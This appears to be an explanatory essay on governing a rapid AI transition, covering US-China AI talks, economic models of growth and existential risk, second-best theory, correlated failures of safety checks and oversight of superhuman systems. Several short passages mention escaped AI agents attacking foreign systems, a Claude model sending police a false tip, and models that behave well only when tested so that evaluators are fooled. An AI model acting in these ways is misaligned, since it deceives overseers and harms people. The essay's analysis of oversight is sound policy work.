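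A channel for reporting incidents is useful because a government attacked by escaped AI agents might otherwise assume that the rival state had sent them. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The next step could follow a Cold War model. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of specified events, such as an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A similar agreement on AI could cover agents that attack foreign systems without orders, or the theft of a frontier model. But a government could report only what it knew, and developers have sometimes taken months to notice what their own models did.

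Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

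Such a promise would be hard to verify even with full details. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon that needs human approval to fire may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove that requirement. The promise may still have some value, because neither army wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake.

Chips are the easiest part of the competition for states to count, but the two governments are using them against each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, and that it is probably many years behind. The controls may preserve an American lead. But if China succeeds in building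 its own chips, foreigners will not easily be able to monitor its supply chain, and an agreement based on counting chips will be harder to reach.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. For AI, the United States might offer medical or energy technology, or civilian chips under inspection, in exchange for verified limits on the largest training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

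## What the arguments assume about institutions

The argument for relying on institutions during a rapid transition has five premises. Each premise is a claim about what institutions can do that depends on an assumption about what they are like, and each of these assumptions has already proved false in at least one case.

| Premise | What it assumes | A case where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
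| Institutions can see the danger | They learn the truth | For 72 days nobody noticed that a Claude model had sent the police a false tip |
| They have the authority to run the risk | They use it for the public good | The Atomic Energy Commission held back an estimate of 45,000 deaths from a reactor accident |
| They answer for their choices | Laws and rulings bind them | Australia kept using Robodebt after tribunal members ruled against it |
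| They can act in time | They can carry out what they decide | The United States left a loophole in its chip export controls for months |
| They can bind rivals | Rival governments also stay bound | The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed after the United States accused Russia of cheating |

Officials learn most of what they know about a model from its developer. If that information is wrong, even a government with a clear mandate, skilled staff and strong legal powers may work on the wrong problem.

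A fair vote gives a government the right to run a risk on the public's behalf without giving officials a reason to keep that risk low. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2007 paper by Matheny, who observes that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and calls extinction risk a market failure because nobody who invests in reducing it notices any benefit. Even a conscientious government has this problem on a larger scale. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if a precaution prevents $100 billion of expected harm spread evenly across the world, Americans get about $4 billion of the benefit. A government that cares only about its own citizens would refuse to pay $10 billion for it.

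Accountability depends on leaders staying bound by rules even when they would rather not be. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the Roman dictator. The Senate could grant a dictator full powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But in 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no time limit, after his army took Rome. The six-month rule worked only while no dictator had soldiers more loyal to him than to the constitution.

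Speed is useful only if the decision is sound, and outsiders still can't tell whether the June order against Anthropic's models prevented any harm.

A treaty also depends on a foreign government meeting the same conditions, and people at home can neither vote that government out nor sue it. Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of four conditions: it learns the truth, wants the public good, can act, and stays bound. If the eight conditions for two governments are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 43 percent.

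Institutions must also keep these qualities while AI changes the institutions themselves. An agency may start the transition with good engineers and lose them to the companies it regulates, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work may stop listening to them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which AI runs the economy. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that rising consumption makes extinction more likely, the AI may underestimate the risk and neglect precautions. A ministry could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale by handing its risk assessments to software that nobody can later correct.

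### A planner who buys more safety as the world gets richer

Some of the most careful work on speed and risk assumes an institution with none of these faults. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, imagines a single planner who sets safety policy for the whole world.

They begin without any policy. The yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the risk over all time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving is e<sup>−X</sup>. They then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year:

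X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

Moving twice as fast halves the time people spend at each level, which halves X. For example, if people must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 1 percent a year, their chance of survival is 61 percent if the stage lasts 50 years and 78 percent if it lasts 25. Standing still is the worst choice in this version, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare standing still to sending the world back to 1924 over and over. Each repeat of the century might be fairly safe, but sooner or later one of the nuclear standoffs would go wrong.

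All of this depends on technology eventually making the world safe, and the planner gives them a reason to expect that it will. The planner decides what share x of potential output people consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is then

δ = δ̄ A<sup>α</sup> x<sup>β</sup>

where δ̄ is a constant. Since α is above 0, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Since β is larger than α, a society can always reduce the risk by keeping its consumption level and spending all further growth on safety.

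At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and badly want to consume more. As in Jones's models, staying alive matters more to people as they get richer, so the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. The risk rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period closer. It also makes the planner stricter about safety today, because there is a better future to protect. But humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the measure of curvature in Jones's models, is above 1.

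In their example, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year. It peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by about 0.4 percent of its value each year. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the example clear.

### Danger that comes from the speed itself

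The model so far covers the danger of having a technology, which Gan calls state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the danger of developing something new. They make this risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each step is equally dangerous at any speed, so going faster doesn't change the total transition risk. If ζ is above 1, going faster increases it.

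With an ideal planner who already spends on safety, a brief burst of speed adds to the risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. The threshold rises this much because the same safety effort protects against several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works this way, but protective equipment does not, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the benefit for this reason. Testing an AI model is more like the equipment, because a thorough test of one model doesn't make the next one safe.

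*Existential Risk and Growth* now treats both dangers together. Its December 2025 version concludes that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. But a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that there can be a limit beyond which faster growth makes the world more dangerous.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They write that their result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes from the model that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". That doesn't follow, because in the model all technology speeds up equally, including the kinds that protect people. The model doesn't cover speeding up AI alone.

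### When policy follows the calendar

The ideal planner responds to every advance at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety policy improves with time but doesn't respond to technology. The yearly risk at time t is A/(1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)<sup>k</sup> and k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If k is 1 or more, the cumulative risk is infinite, so faster growth makes catastrophe certain.

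A simpler example shows why. Suppose the first generation of AI models carries a risk of 1 percent a year, the second 2 percent, and so on, until a safety law removes the risk. With one new generation a year and a law after four years, the risks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, or 10 percent. Now suppose developers release two generations a year. If the law still arrives after the fourth generation, people spend half as long with each one, and the total falls to 5 percent. If the law still takes four years, people live through eight generations, and the total rises to 18 percent.

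Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether governments respond to the technology or keep to their own timetable. Real governments do some of both. Legislators can draft a bill within weeks in response to a frightening model, but hearings, hiring and rule-making take about as long as they did before.

Governments also spend less on safety than the ideal planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that about $100 million a year was spent specifically on such risks in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far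 too low because it leaves out the cost of ordinary regulation.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, had already objected to the planner itself. A reader quotes his criticism in the comments on an early draft of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). Assuming a planner who weighs consumption against danger for all humanity is, in Shulman's words, "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He points out that such a planner would never pay for nuclear arsenals, so by the same reasoning the world would have none. Countries build them because they fear one another, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

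The objection also applies to the later versions, since they keep the single planner. It doesn't refute the idea that richer societies buy more safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. But at the 2 percent annual growth in their example, people become only about 22 percent richer in ten years. Rising wealth is therefore unlikely to make governments much more careful in the few years that many AI developers expect the transition to take.

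### The theory of second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973) showed that if one condition for the best outcome fails and nobody can restore it, meeting the remaining conditions is no longer generally the best policy and may make things worse. So when a government can't meet every condition for a safe transition, trying to meet as many as it can may be a mistake.

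Imagine a factory that pollutes a river. Each unit it makes costs $2 to produce and does $6 of damage, and buyers will pay $10 minus $1 for every unit sold. The best outcome is two units. The table shows the net benefit to society, with the damage included:

| | No pollution tax | A tax of $6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | $0 | $1.50 |
| Many competitors | −$16 | $2 |

A monopolist makes only four units to keep the price up, which also limits pollution. Competitors would make eight. Breaking up the monopoly helps a little if there is a tax, but does great harm if there isn't. The best outcome requires both competition and the tax, yet a government that can't pass the tax should leave the monopoly alone.

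Openness that nobody can enforce may work the same way. Suppose a developer's models have ten dangerous faults a year. If the developer has no duty to publish them, it searches hard, finds eight and quietly fixes them, which leaves two. Now suppose a law requires it to publish every fault it finds, but no regulator can make it search. Each publication brings bad headlines, so the developer searches less, finds three and fixes those, which leaves seven. The public then knows more but is in more danger. If a regulator could also require a thorough search, the developer would find eight again, and outsiders who read about them might help find another.

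These numbers are invented. California's SB 53 also creates this incentive, but nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to it. Anthropic widened its search after its first embarrassing disclosure, so bad publicity doesn't always make a company stop searching.

Openness can also help when an institution has no power to enforce anything itself. The tribunal that heard the Robodebt cases couldn't stop the scheme, but the courts could. If the tribunal had published its decisions, thousands of other people might have learned that they could challenge their debts in court.

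The theory's critics have a point when people use it against every partial reform. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes it as filling "imaginary economic boxes". *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* defends the theory and extends it from policies to the principles behind them, but also argues that its implications in any one field are more specific than people usually think. For AI, it is more useful to ask which conditions depend on each other. A duty to report incidents needs a duty to look for them, and a power to block models quickly needs a quick review. It would be risky to pass only one of either pair and expect half the benefit.

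### Checks that fail together

Several imperfect checks can protect people very well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss the same model is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables all four checks 5 percent of the time, the chance that a dangerous model gets through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5 percent, which is about 500 times as high.

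| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.01% |
| The same four checks with a shared cause of failure | 5.01% |
| A fifth check that the shared cause also disables | 5.001% |
| A fifth check that the shared cause cannot affect | 0.5% |

If a check misses one dangerous model in ten, adding a second check with the same miss rate but a different weakness cuts the danger to a tenth, whereas adding another check of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

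The emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had this problem. There were more than a dozen, which was ample protection against ordinary breakdowns. But the tsunami of March 2011 flooded generators and electrical equipment throughout the site, and only one generator could still supply power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It kept two reactors from overheating, but three others melted down.

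Different AI overseers can fail for the same reason. A company's safety team, an embedded evaluator, a government tester and an auditor may all rely on records that the company keeps. If those records are wrong, or if a model has learned to behave well whenever it is being tested, all four can approve a model that is unsafe. They may also share a source of funding, a preferred test or a belief about which dangers are realistic.

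Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider redundant safeguards in an appendix and assume that each fails independently. Under that assumption, the risk eventually falls by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent in their main example. But a shared cause of failure would set a minimum level of risk that adding more of the same safeguards couldn't reduce. If that minimum stayed above zero, their model implies that a catastrophe would eventually happen. Money for a fifth evaluator might therefore be better spent on a different kind of safeguard, such as records the company can't alter or a physical way to cut off a data center's power.

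### Rulers who understand far more than the people they rule

Rost, who heads an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks superintelligence could be a shared cause of failure for government. He claims that theories of good government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He argues that nobody noticed this assumption because it has always been true.

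To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could suspend or replace it, and would have to renew its powers regularly. He assumes that it honestly tries to do its job. He tries out six standards on existing institutions, then applies them to this system.

| Standard | What it requires | Existing example | Rost's verdict on the imagined system |
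|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a program that helps judges assess offenders | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | A forum can question and sanction it | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power, even if it means well | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
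| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can survive its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

His most useful finding is that a superintelligent system could fail all these standards at once. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on whether people could evaluate what the system did, and all three would fail if they couldn't. With a central bank, a weakness in one check leaves the others working. Even if the bank explains its decisions badly, its governor still has to testify, and politicians can appoint someone else.

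Rost separates two reasons why people might not follow a system's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque because nobody has the tools to read it, which researchers might solve. Or it may be incomprehensible because no human mind could follow it even with full access. Only incomprehensibility creates the deeper problem, and he expects it because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

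Rost considers the objection that standards from democratic theory will obviously condemn a ruler no citizen can understand. He argues that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't condemn everything. A more serious difficulty is that he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to stop the usual checks from working, so the checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. Whether a real superintelligence would create such a gap is still an open question.

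The example of expert agencies, such as central banks, suggests that people can oversee someone who understands much more than they do. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is near its target, hire economists to question the central bank's reasoning, and replace its leaders. They need to judge results, which takes less knowledge than producing them.

Similar minds aren't enough either, because overseers who are able to understand something can still lack the power to inspect or stop it. COMPAS used fairly simple statistics that an expert could have followed, but its developer claimed trade secrecy. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use its scores, with written warnings about its limits. In 2012, twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed EU law on strikes and other collective action. They understood the proposal, but they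 could only make the Commission review it. The Commission later withdrew it, citing a lack of support among governments.

Judging by results works poorly for a one-off catastrophe, however. A central bank gets new inflation figures every month, but an agency that guards against extinction has no regular results to check its estimates against. If the agency puts the yearly risk at 0.1 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, there is still about a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence that the agency was right. Rost's worry is therefore strongest for the decisions that matter most in this transition, even if he overstates how much understanding oversight usually requires.

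Regulators could use AI to narrow the gap. An AI reviewer could break a system's long argument into short steps, and people could check a sample of them. People could also plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models. But a reviewer that shares the flaws of the system it reviews could fail for the same reason, even if it came from a different developer. Rost considers only a single governing system but allows that several with different aims might check one another. People would still need a way to stop all of these systems without relying on advice from any of them.

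### Comparing real institutions with real alternatives

Any institution looks faulty when compared with a perfect one. The economist Harold Demsetz called this comparison the "nirvana approach" in *Information and Efficiency* (Demsetz, 1969). He recommended comparing "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He also warned of three fallacies: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different.

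Demsetz was mainly criticizing economists who found a fault in a market and concluded that the government should fix it, as if a real government would carry out the ideal solution. His criticism applies equally to someone who lists the failures of the FAA or the Atomic Energy Commission and concludes that AI companies should regulate themselves, because that person assumes the companies would do better. A pledge of self-restraint often depends on people being different from how they are, since managers would have to give up a lead that their investors are paying for.

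Insurers can make companies more careful by charging more to cover dangerous products, but they have no reason to charge for the risk of a disaster that would leave nobody alive to make a claim. Bostrom lists many ways a pause can backfire, but these count against pausing only when compared with the ways continuing could go wrong.

Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says that Demsetz's well-known paper on the origins of private property "exemplifies perfectly" the approach Demsetz condemned two years later. In Cole's view, Demsetz claimed to compare institutions in that paper but analyzed only one.

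A fair comparison of regulation and self-regulation counts the mistakes made under each, rather than judging either against an agency that never errs. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A regulator lets three of the dangerous ones through and wrongly blocks 18 safe ones. Without the regulator, the developers would release six of the dangerous ones and hold back two safe ones. The regulator therefore stops three more dangerous models but blocks 16 more safe ones, so it is the better choice if a dangerous release does more than about five times as much harm as a mistaken block. That is clearly true of a model that might kill millions of people, but it might not be true of one that might give bad legal advice.

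Nobody has real figures of this kind for AI, because most of the proposed institutions don't exist yet and the rest are new. Governments could start collecting them by giving the same models to several evaluators, including some models with deliberately planted faults. They could then publish how many faults each evaluator missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how often the evaluators missed the same fault.
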